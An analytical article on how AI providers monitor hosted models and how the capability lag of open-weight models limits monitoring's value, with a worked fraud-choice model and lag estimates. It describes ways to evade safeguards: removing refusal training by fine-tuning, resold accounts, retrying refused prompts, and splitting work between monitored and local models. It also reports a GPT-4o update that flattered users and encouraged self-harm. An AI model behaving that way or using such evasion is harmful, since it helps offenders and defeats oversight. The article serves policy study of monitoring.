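# How the capability gap between hosted and local AI models sets the value of API monitoring

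## What is API monitoring, and what can a blocked user turn to?

API monitoring means that a company inspects how people use an AI model running on its servers, and can block requests, ban accounts and report users. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. The term also covers chat apps such as ChatGPT, because their messages and replies pass through the company's servers too. Companies monitor use to catch fraud, hacking, child sexual abuse material, plans for violence and similar abuses. But a person whom one company stops can often switch to another model, possibly one that nobody monitors.

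### Weights, and who holds them

A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who can.

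A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so the public can use it only through services the developer controls or licenses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as DeepSeek R1 or Meta's Llama 4. Customers can use some closed models only through a single app, and can call others from their own code. They can also fine-tune a few, which means training them a little further on new examples to change how they behave. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but most come without the training code or data, and some carry restrictive licences. These limits hardly matter for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

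A hosted model runs on someone else's servers. A local model is an open-weight model running on hardware that the user controls. The public can use closed models only in hosted form. Open-weight models can be hosted or local, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### What a provider can do because the requests pass through its servers

A provider receives each request to its hosted model and can log it. It can also run classifiers, which are programs that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that a provider can also monitor the pattern of a user's behaviour, the model's internal computations, and the working text that many models write before they answer. When the provider detects possible misuse, it can block or alter the answer, flag the account for a human reviewer, or shut the system down. It can also ask customers to prove who they are before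 it serves them.

Providers use these powers on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. In the same period, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals. The company also reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child-abuse reports. It is hard to say how much harm the bans prevented, because one person can hold several accounts and Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using the service from an unsupported country.

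A Canadian case shows how monitoring can lead to a ban, and where it can fail. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy. The company considered going to the police but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent planning. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police allege that the account's holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge about eight months after the detection. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would report the same account under them today. She also disclosed that the suspect had used a second ChatGPT account,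 which OpenAI's system for catching repeat violators missed and the company found only after the suspect's name became public.

So the ban alone did not keep this person off ChatGPT, let alone other models. The referral was the step that might have mattered, and OpenAI could consider one only because the conversations took place on its own service. What a provider learns about misuse because it happens where the provider can see it is called visibility. Visibility also helps when a user is breaking into a company's network, because the provider can often identify the company from the requests and warn it.

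Finally, a provider can withdraw the model itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and users did not have to install anything.

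### What ends when the weights are published

OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. Hugging Face could take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues think such removals deter many casual users, but existing copies would still work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Their point carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the paper.

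When a user runs a downloaded model, the developer also loses its other powers. Requests never reach the developer, so it has nothing to log and no account to ban. It can't enforce filters either. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs, and although a developer may publish one with the weights, the user can leave it switched off.

Unlike API monitoring, refusal training travels with the model file. Developers train a model on examples of declining harmful requests, and the resulting tendency becomes part of the weights. But this training mostly changes when the model will answer and leaves its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can remove the tendency with further training, and according to Tse and colleagues a small number of harmful examples is enough. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global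 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, at least for biology, since a user cannot restore knowledge the model never had.

Most users would not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable them. Once one competent team has stripped a model's safeguards and republished it, other users only need to know how to download a file. Even in the official versions, the safeguards may do little to stop users. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two leading open-weight models through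 simulated hacking tasks and found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". One of the two, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

### Four routes to a model

Somebody whom a provider has blocked, or who expects a block, has roughly four ways of getting at a capable model.

A blocked user's most obvious option is to stay with a closed model on its provider's own service, by opening a new account or making requests look more innocent. This usually gives the user the strongest model available, but also the closest monitoring. That monitoring is far from perfect. Bengio and colleagues cite a public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks that got leading models to break their developers' rules. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning a hosted model, where the provider allows it, can also override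 its safeguards.

Stolen or resold access lets a blocked user reach the same closed model, on the same servers, through somebody else's account. There is a market for such access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on attackers who combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The provider still receives these requests, and its classifiers can still react to them, but it can no longer link them to the person making them. If it bans the account, it blocks the reseller or the customer whose access was stolen, and the actual user moves on to another account.

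A blocked user can also turn to open-weight models on other companies' servers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes three places where an open-weight model can run: the user's own machines, general-purpose computers rented from a cloud company, and a dedicated hosting service that offers ready-made access to many models. The model's developer doesn't see the requests by default in any of them. But a dedicated host knows which models its customers are using, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with it. Hosts largely decide for themselves whether to look for misuse. Some may look carefully, but a user who wants to avoid scrutiny needs to find only one that doesn't. Renting a cloud machine is closer to running a model locally, since the customer installs and runs the software.

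No outsider can see what a user does with a local model, but the user needs the hardware and skill to run it. While a small open-weight model will run on a personal computer, Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and technical expertise. They expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A lone user will often have to use something weaker than the best open-weight model.

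| Route | Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | What stands in the user's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its provider's service | Provider's servers | The provider, which can tie them to an account | Refusals, filters, bans, referral to police |
| Closed model through stolen or resold access | Provider's servers | The provider, but under someone else's account | Refusals and filters; bans hit the wrong person |
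| Open-weight model at a host that monitors little | Host's servers | The host, if it looks | Refusal training, unless the host offers a stripped version |
| Local model | User's own hardware | Only the user | Refusal training, until someone removes it; cost of hardware |

Theft of a closed model's weights would be worse than anything in the table, because the model could then run on hardware that no provider controls. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

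Nobody monitors a model that runs locally, and some hosted models are effectively unmonitored too, such as an open-weight model on a host that doesn't care how it is used. A developer can, however, keep control of an open-weight model until it publishes the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI could have monitored and banned users just as OpenAI does. It can still monitor customers who stay on its own service, though they are free to leave.

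A blocked user can turn to the unmonitored option, which is the best model they can reach without effective misuse monitoring, whether local or hosted. The capability gap is the difference, at a given date, between what that model can do and what the best monitored model can do.

### Compared with what?

A count of bans or blocked requests measures a provider's enforcement activity. The harm prevented depends on what the blocked users do next. Some give up, which is deterrence. Others switch to another model, another provider or an older method, which is displacement. How much harm is prevented in those cases depends on how much worse off the switch leaves them.

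Kapoor and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate about releasing model weights. They argued that critics should judge an open-weight model by the misuse it adds beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already allow. In 2024 they looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had failed to establish the marginal risk for most of them. The same reasoning applies in reverse to monitoring. A provider should get credit for the harm a user would have done with its model minus the harm the user does without it.

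A user might ask for a phishing letter, a message that poses as a bank or an employer to trick the reader into handing over a password. Language models have been good at this kind of short, persuasive prose for years, so if a provider refuses, the user can get a letter of about the same quality from a free model within the hour. The provider may also lose the ability to monitor the user, who will probably write future letters somewhere else.

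Which model a user can reach may matter a great deal if the user wants a zero-day, a flaw in widely used software that its makers do not know about. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from spring 2026, had found thousands of such flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system. Such abilities can appear abruptly, as tests of a related skill, breaking into a network, show. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Both GPT-6 models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help from them. But if finding flaws is at all similar, a user whom monitoring pushes back to a weaker model could end up with no zero-day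 at all, whereas the letter-writer lost an hour.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers it unclear how large a practical advance Mythos Preview was in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. No existing benchmark for finding flaws in source code is still hard enough to tell the top models apart. The number of flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose sharply when the model came out, but some of that increase may be due to companies searching harder than ever before.

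## How does the capability gap enter the value of monitoring?

The letter-writer and the zero-day hunter lose very different amounts when a provider turns them away. How much each loses depends on how well the unmonitored option would serve them and whether they would bother to use it. A simple model of the user's choice, mostly borrowed from the economics of crime, shows how these two factors combine.

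### Offending as a choice

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first came out in 1968, assumed that offenders weigh costs and benefits like everybody else. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. For an offence that brings in Y, with a probability p of conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing f in money, Becker wrote the expected utility as

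p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U is the value the person puts on an amount of money. Raising p or f makes the offence less attractive, so people commit fewer of them. Becker added in a footnote that the number also depends on the risks and punishments for competing offences, because offenders switch among them.

A user who expects a provider to stop them can likewise switch to another AI model. But monitoring can also keep a fraudster from getting any money, if the provider blocks the fraud in time. Becker's formula leaves out this effect, because it assumes that a convicted thief is punished but still gets the proceeds.

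### Stay, move or give up

Suppose a fraudster wants an AI model's help with one attempt. On the monitored hosted model, the attempt would succeed with probability s_H if nobody interfered, but monitoring stops it with probability d. On the unmonitored model, it succeeds with probability s_U. A success earns the fraudster G and harms society by D. Using the two models costs c_H and c_U, which include hardware, set-up time and skill as well as fees. If the provider stops the attempt, the fraudster also loses F, for example from having to replace a banned account or risking a police investigation.

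| Choice | Expected payoff to the fraudster | Harm that monitoring prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the hosted model | (1 − d)·s_H·G − c_H − d·F | d·s_H·D |
| Move to the unmonitored option | s_U·G − c_U | (s_H − s_U)·D |
| Give up | 0 | s_H·D |

The fraudster picks whichever choice pays best. The last column compares the result with what would happen if the provider offered the same hosted model without monitoring it. In that case, the fraudster would use the hosted model and do s_H·D of harm on average. If the fraudster stays despite monitoring, the provider stops a share d of that harm, assuming the fraudster never retries a stopped attempt. If the fraudster moves, society gains only because the fraud is less likely to succeed. The term s_H − s_U is the capability gap on this one task.

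Giving up is a realistic option for many people. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, a guide for police analysts, says that a blocked offender need not offend somewhere else, and that temptation and opportunity matter a great deal.

The last column puts the marginal-risk reasoning of Kapoor and colleagues into numbers. Their framework has six steps. The analyst first defines the threat by identifying the attackers, their resources and their methods, then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. The last two are to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and to state the uncertainties and assumptions. For monitoring, the existing risk is s_U·D, the harm the fraudster could do anyway. Existing defences such as spam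 filters and bank checks lower both s_H and s_U, and may do more than any AI provider can.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that a model behind an API is safe just because its provider could monitor it. They doubted that a provider could reliably detect misuse when users search software for flaws, because defenders make the same requests. Estimates of d therefore need evidence as much as estimates of the gap do.

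### A worked example

In this invented example, a fraud attempt on the hosted model succeeds 30% of the time if nobody stops it, and monitoring stops 40% of attempts. Success brings the fraudster $50,000 and does $100,000 of harm. Access costs $200 for the hosted model and $500 for the unmonitored option, and a stopped attempt brings a $1,000 penalty. Without monitoring, the average attempt on the hosted model would do $30,000 of harm. With monitoring, the fraudster's expected profit from staying on the hosted model is 0.6 × 0.30 × $50,000 − $200 − $400, or $8,400, where the $400 is the expected penalty.

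If the fraudster would succeed only 5% of the time with the unmonitored model, moving to it is worth $2,000 to them. They stay, and monitoring prevents $12,000 of harm per attempt. If they would succeed 25% of the time, moving is worth $12,000 and they leave. The provider no longer stops any attempts, but monitoring still prevents $5,000 of harm per attempt because the fraudster succeeds slightly less often than before. At 30%, the two models are equally good, so the fraudster moves and monitoring prevents nothing, even though the provider's detection system works as well as before.

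This fraudster gives up only under rather extreme assumptions. Suppose the unmonitored option succeeds 0.5% of the time and monitoring stops 99% of attempts. The fraudster would then lose an average of $1,040 by staying with the monitored option and $250 by moving to the unmonitored one, so the fraudster gives up and monitoring prevents the full $30,000.

With the original 40% detection rate, the fraudster switches to the unmonitored model once s_U passes about 0.18. Below that point the fraudster stays, so improvements in the unmonitored option do society no harm and monitoring still prevents $12,000. Above it, each percentage point of improvement in the unmonitored option reduces the value of monitoring by $1,000. The value barely jumps at the switching point because the fraudster, like society, cares about the chance of success, and leaves roughly when the weaker model offers better odds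 than the stronger, monitored one. So if access costs and the penalty are small compared with the gain, monitoring is worth about the smaller of d·s_H·D and (s_H − s_U)·D. In that case, the capability gap limits how much monitoring can be worth against anyone who doesn't give up.

Switching costs can raise that ceiling. If the unmonitored option cost $5,000 to set up instead of $500, the fraudster with a 25% chance there would stay on the hosted model, and monitoring would prevent $12,000 instead of $5,000.

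A fraudster's move to a weaker model is an example of what criminologists call benign displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* describes displacement as benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original would have. In the guide's example, a target area has 100 fewer crimes after a police operation, and a comparison area has 50 more. Half of the crime moved, but the operation still prevented 50 crimes. The same arithmetic applies to a provider's bans, except that the success rate may fall instead of the number of attempts.

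### What if a stopped fraudster tries again?

The $12,000 figure is based on the assumption that fraudsters give up once they are stopped. That seems unlikely if they could finish the job with a downloaded model. If every stopped fraudster retries with the unmonitored model, monitoring only changes the success rate from s_H to s_U in the share of cases it catches, and the harm it prevents becomes d·(s_H − s_U)·D.

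The chance to retry lowers the value of monitoring from $12,000 to $10,000 when the unmonitored model is weak. When that model is stronger, the value falls from $5,000 to $2,000, because the chance to retry also changes which model the fraudster tries first. Without a retry, the fraudster avoided the hosted model because getting caught there meant losing everything. With a retry, the fraudster starts with the hosted model and gets to use it 60% of the time, which contributes $8,400 to the expected value. The other 40% of the time, the fraudster can still turn to the unmonitored model, worth $12,000. Trying the hosted model first is therefore worth $13,200, more than the $12,000 from going straight to the unmonitored one.

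| Success rate on unmonitored option | Detection rate | Payoff from staying | Payoff from moving | Choice if a stopped attempt is lost | Harm prevented | Harm prevented with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | $8,400 | $2,000 | Stay | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% | 40% | $8,400 | $12,000 | Move | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 30% | 40% | $8,400 | $14,500 | Move | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5% | 99% | −$1,040 | −$250 | Give up | $30,000 | $30,000 |

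Retries don't change the last row, because the unmonitored option is so poor that nobody would pay $500 to fall back on it.

The formula with retries is probably more accurate for a determined attacker. Under it, the value of monitoring is proportional to the gap even when the gap is large, so any progress in open-weight models reduces that value. But an attacker can't always restart a stopped attempt elsewhere, because the provider may already have warned the target or gone to the police, and a half-finished intrusion may fail once interrupted.

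### Stricter monitoring and lost visibility

A provider can make staying less attractive to the fraudster by raising either the detection rate or the penalty. In the example, raising the detection rate by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, lowers the value of staying by $640, while raising the penalty by a tenth lowers it by only $40. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and he showed that in his formula this holds only if offenders like taking risks. With monitoring, the fraudster need not like risk for this to hold, because a fraudster who is stopped also loses the proceeds.

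However, better detection may add very little when the unmonitored option is good. Assuming again that stopped attempts are lost, the fraudster with a 25% chance of success with that option stays on the hosted model as long as the detection rate is below 17.5%. At a 17% detection rate, monitoring prevents $5,100 of harm per attempt. At 20%, the fraudster has left the hosted model and monitoring prevents $5,000, the same amount as at 99%.

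The provider has also stopped seeing the fraudster. Suppose it learns enough from each detected attempt to prevent another $10,000 of harm, for instance by warning other victims of the same gang. At a 17% detection rate, that adds $1,700, bringing the total harm prevented to $6,800. Raising the detection rate from 17% to 20% would then increase the harm by $1,800.

The value of the lost information depends on what other sources defenders have. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six, including capability tests, underground forums and forensic work. If every attacker moved to a local model, most of these sources would remain, but defenders would lose the information from provider logs, the source that shows exactly how attackers use an API. Forensic work starts only after someone has been attacked.

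Sometimes it is better to drive the fraudster away from the hosted model. The fraudster who has a 5% chance of success with the weak, unmonitored model and retries when stopped will try the hosted model first, and monitoring prevents $10,000 of harm. If the penalty rises to $20,000, perhaps because the provider starts reporting fraudsters to the police, trying the hosted model first is worth only $1,600 to the fraudster, against $2,000 for going straight to the weak model. The fraudster then never uses the strong model, and the harm prevented rises to $25,000. The provider would see only one fewer ban in its statistics. So scaring fraudsters off can be worth the lost visibility when the capability gap is large, but probably isn't when the gap is small.

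A provider might also keep quiet about what it detects. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compared iron bars on a window with a safe inside the house. A thief who sees the bars may go to another house. A thief who can't tell whether there is a safe chooses houses as before, but takes less from a house that has one. Similarly, the fraudster decides whether to stay based on the detection rate they expect, while the actual rate determines how many attempts fail. Suppose the fraudster with a 25% chance of success elsewhere thinks the provider catches 10% of attempts when it really catches 40%. They stay, and if they again can't retry, monitoring prevents $12,000 instead of the $5,000 it would prevent if they knew the real rate and left. Such a secret may not last long. Even in Shavell's analysis, thieves learn from experience how common safes are.

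Shavell also found that when one household takes a precaution such as installing bars, the thief goes next door, but when every household does, stealing pays less and thieves do less of it. AI companies could get some of this effect if every host of a capable model monitored its customers, but not all of it, because a local model has no host to monitor its use.

The effect of monitoring also depends on how much an offender stands to gain. Hui-Wen and Png (1994), in *Private Security*, concluded that security is more likely to divert criminals than to deter them when the property is more valuable or other victims are easier to find. The choice model gives the same result on both points. The unmonitored option is worth its $500 cost if it succeeds more than 1% of the time with $50,000 at stake, or more than 0.1% of the time with $500,000 at stake. Monitoring may well persuade petty offenders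 to give up, but people after large sums will try almost any alternative that has a chance of working.

### Different attackers, different gaps

So far we have considered one fraudster and one s_U at a time, but users differ in skill and hardware, so they face different gaps on the same day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the concern is highly motivated attackers. Users who lack the skill or incentive have a low s_U or a high c_U, while highly motivated attackers may have neither.

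*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference. When a company withholds a model, each kind of actor finds an adequate substitute after a random time, at its own average rate of λ per year. Releasing the weights then adds q·e^(−λt) to what an actor can be expected to do after t years, where q is how useful the model is to them. Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, which gives them a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so release adds only 39% of the model's usefulness at that date. For opportunists with almost no alternatives, λ is close to zero and release adds almost all of the model's usefulness.

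Commey's parameters are also illustrative. Across 2,048 simulated combinations of them, controlled access was the best policy in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and 38.2% in the highest quarter. This pattern suggests that keeping a model behind a provider is most valuable when many would-be attackers can't find a replacement. Unlike a model of the fraudster's choice, Commey's simulation also counts the defenders who lose access when a company withholds an AI model.

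When actors differ in skill, a provider's ban count can be a misleading measure of the benefit of monitoring. Suppose 100 fraudsters have the payoffs of the worked example, except where noted, and can't retry. Ninety are novices with a 5% chance of success on the unmonitored model, and each does $100,000 of harm if they succeed. The other ten are skilled, with a 25% chance on the unmonitored model, and each does $1 million of harm if they succeed. The novices stay on the hosted model, where the provider stops 36 of them on average and prevents $1.08 million of harm. The skilled fraudsters all move to the weaker, unmonitored model, which prevents another $500,000. Nearly a third of the benefit therefore comes from people who never appear in the ban count. If the skilled group's unmonitored model became as capable as the hosted one, monitoring would no longer prevent that $500,000 of harm,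 but the provider would still ban 36 people.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Under the choice model, monitoring is worthless once an equally good unmonitored model exists. Some developers have built similar reasoning into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies considered competitors' models when judging how much risk their own models added. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time allowed them to relax safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protections, on the grounds that their own safeguards would then do less to reduce overall risk.

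Williams and colleagues name three conditions for this to be true of misuse, and doubt all of them. Attackers have to know about the riskier model. If half of the fraudsters in the worked example have never heard of an unmonitored option that succeeds 30% of the time, they stay on the hosted model, and monitoring prevents an average of $6,000 per fraudster instead of nothing. Switching also has to be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, but not always, and that moving from a closed to an open-weight model is among the harder switches. These two objections mean that the choice model underestimates the value of monitoring.

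Their other condition is that attackers gain nothing from using two models together. When that fails, comparing the two models separately can greatly overstate what a provider that monitors well achieves. A fraudster could send innocent-looking parts of the job to the strong hosted model and do the suspicious parts on a weak local one. Suppose this combination succeeds 28% of the time and the provider notices nothing. Monitoring then prevents only $2,000 in losses per attempt, even if the local model alone would succeed just 5% of the time.

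The gap could even be negative. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers can make open-weight models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the safety training and fine-tuning for attacks. A fraudster who knew of such a model would already be using it, but one who found it only after being banned would do more harm than if the provider had left them alone, an outcome the policing literature calls malign displacement. It is unclear how often this happens. It requires a user who is capable of running the better model but hadn't looked for it before the ban.

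Monitoring can also slow an attempt without stopping it, so a single probability of stopping attempts doesn't capture its full value. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) models this delay. It starts with a curve showing a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm after a given number of days using an assistant without safeguards. Testers then measure how long it takes to get round the safeguards and replace banned accounts. Adding that time shifts the curve, so that a novice needs longer to reach the same chance of success. Combining the shifted curve with estimates of how many novices try, how long they keep trying and how much damage a success does gives the expected harm. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant gives the harm the assistant adds.

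This is more realistic about persistent users, for whom a ban means a delay. But it assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that novices send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. It leaves out people who switch to another model partway through or whom safeguards deter from starting. It could account for an open-weight model only through its estimate of what novices can do without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and accept that some of its assumptions are false.

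Better parameters are hard to find. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one way to estimate the parameters. It defines scenarios by type of attacker, target and method, such as a ransomware attack on a small company. For each scenario, it first estimates the risk without significant use of AI, and then how much AI would add. But this gives the contribution of AI as a whole. Valuing monitoring would require a second estimate, for the same attackers using only unmonitored models.

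The choice between these two baselines affects how safe the result looks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the danger of comparing each new model with the riskiest ones already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows without anyone noticing. The same thing happens in the worked example. As the success rate on the unmonitored option rises from 5% to 25% to 30%, the harm that monitoring prevents falls from $12,000 to $5,000 to nothing, while the harm that still occurs rises from $18,000 to $25,000 to $30,000. At 30%, a provider could correctly conclude that its monitoring no longer makes a difference, even though fraud is at its highest.

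## How far behind are open-weight models?

The fraudster's choice depended on s_H and s_U, the chances of success with the best monitored model and the best unmonitored one. Nobody has measured these for real offenders. Researchers have given closed and open-weight models the same tests and estimated how many months behind the open-weight models are. Most recent estimates lie between three and seven months. The estimates differ partly because researchers tested different skills and partly because they counted the months differently.

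### Turning test scores into months

Two models rarely have scores on exactly the same benchmarks, and a benchmark can't separate the best models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. On that scale, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) 158.

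Scales like this borrow an idea from school examinations, where examiners estimate how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out a simple version. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's counterpart in the US government.) Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

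p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half of the time. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks.

On CAISI's charts, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose a closed model is 400 points ahead of an open-weight one. If the open-weight model solves a task half the time, the closed one solves it 91% of the time. If the open-weight model solves it 1% of the time, the closed one solves it about 9% of the time. The same 400-point gap therefore makes s_H − s_U 41 percentage points on the first task and about 8 on the second.

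A gap in points can be converted to months using a chart of scores over time. One rising line shows the best closed model's score at each date, and a lower line shows the best open-weight model's. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag, or how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 points in Epoch AI's data. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so on the raw scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But both scores could be off by several points, so Epoch treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. Kimi K2.6 probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro under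 that rule, which makes the lag shorter.

The gap in points and the lag in time can change at different rates. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by three days. If nobody releases a better model for two months, the gap stays the same and the lag grows by two months.

How much a month of lag matters also depends on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, published *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can finish half of the time, based on how long the task takes people. On these estimates, closed models can handle tasks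 roughly 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the task length doubled every 2.75 months instead, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

In Mozilla's fit, open-weight models are also doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both rates held, the gap would close in about eleven months. One trend line is weak evidence for that projection, and Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

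### From about a year to a few months

Epoch AI's older work put the lag at about a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives that figure. The report probably relies on the older data, since it covers evidence only up to December 2025, before the 2026 estimates were made. A year was about right for the early period. By Epoch AI's count, it took about 14 months for an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, to catch up with GPT-4. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an interactive chart based on a different index, shows the gap peaking at 9.8 months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

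In October 2025, Epoch AI published a much lower average of 3.5 months for the period since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in points averaged 7, with an interval from 0 to 14. Both gaps varied widely over that period. They closed temporarily in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and opened again when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

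Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, was four months and 8 points. This is weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and Epoch had also changed its method. In October, Epoch averaged the lag over score levels. In May, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. With the May method, the lag grows each day between open-weight releases, so a long wait counts in full.

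The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 5% rule is a sensible way to handle noisy data, but it favours the open-weight model in every close call.

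In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, extended the calculation to 3 December 2026. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he measured the time between the first day a public closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the weights came out. Apart from the index, his method is almost the same as Epoch's stricter rule, so his results are better compared with Epoch's six-month figure than with its four-month one.

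| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

An open-weight model's lag is smallest on its release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached its score. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was then 177 days behind. So a user willing to use any open-weight model, as a criminal probably would be, was about three months behind, while an organisation that avoided Chinese models was about six months behind.

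The 93-day lag is about half the earlier six months, but the gap in ability may not have narrowed, because closed models were also improving faster. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the next month Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Kimi K3.1 Pro were level with Fable 5.1 on ECI too, which is only a guess, it would trail Fable 5.2 by 8 points, exactly the average gap in early 2026.

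### How large is the gap in hacking?

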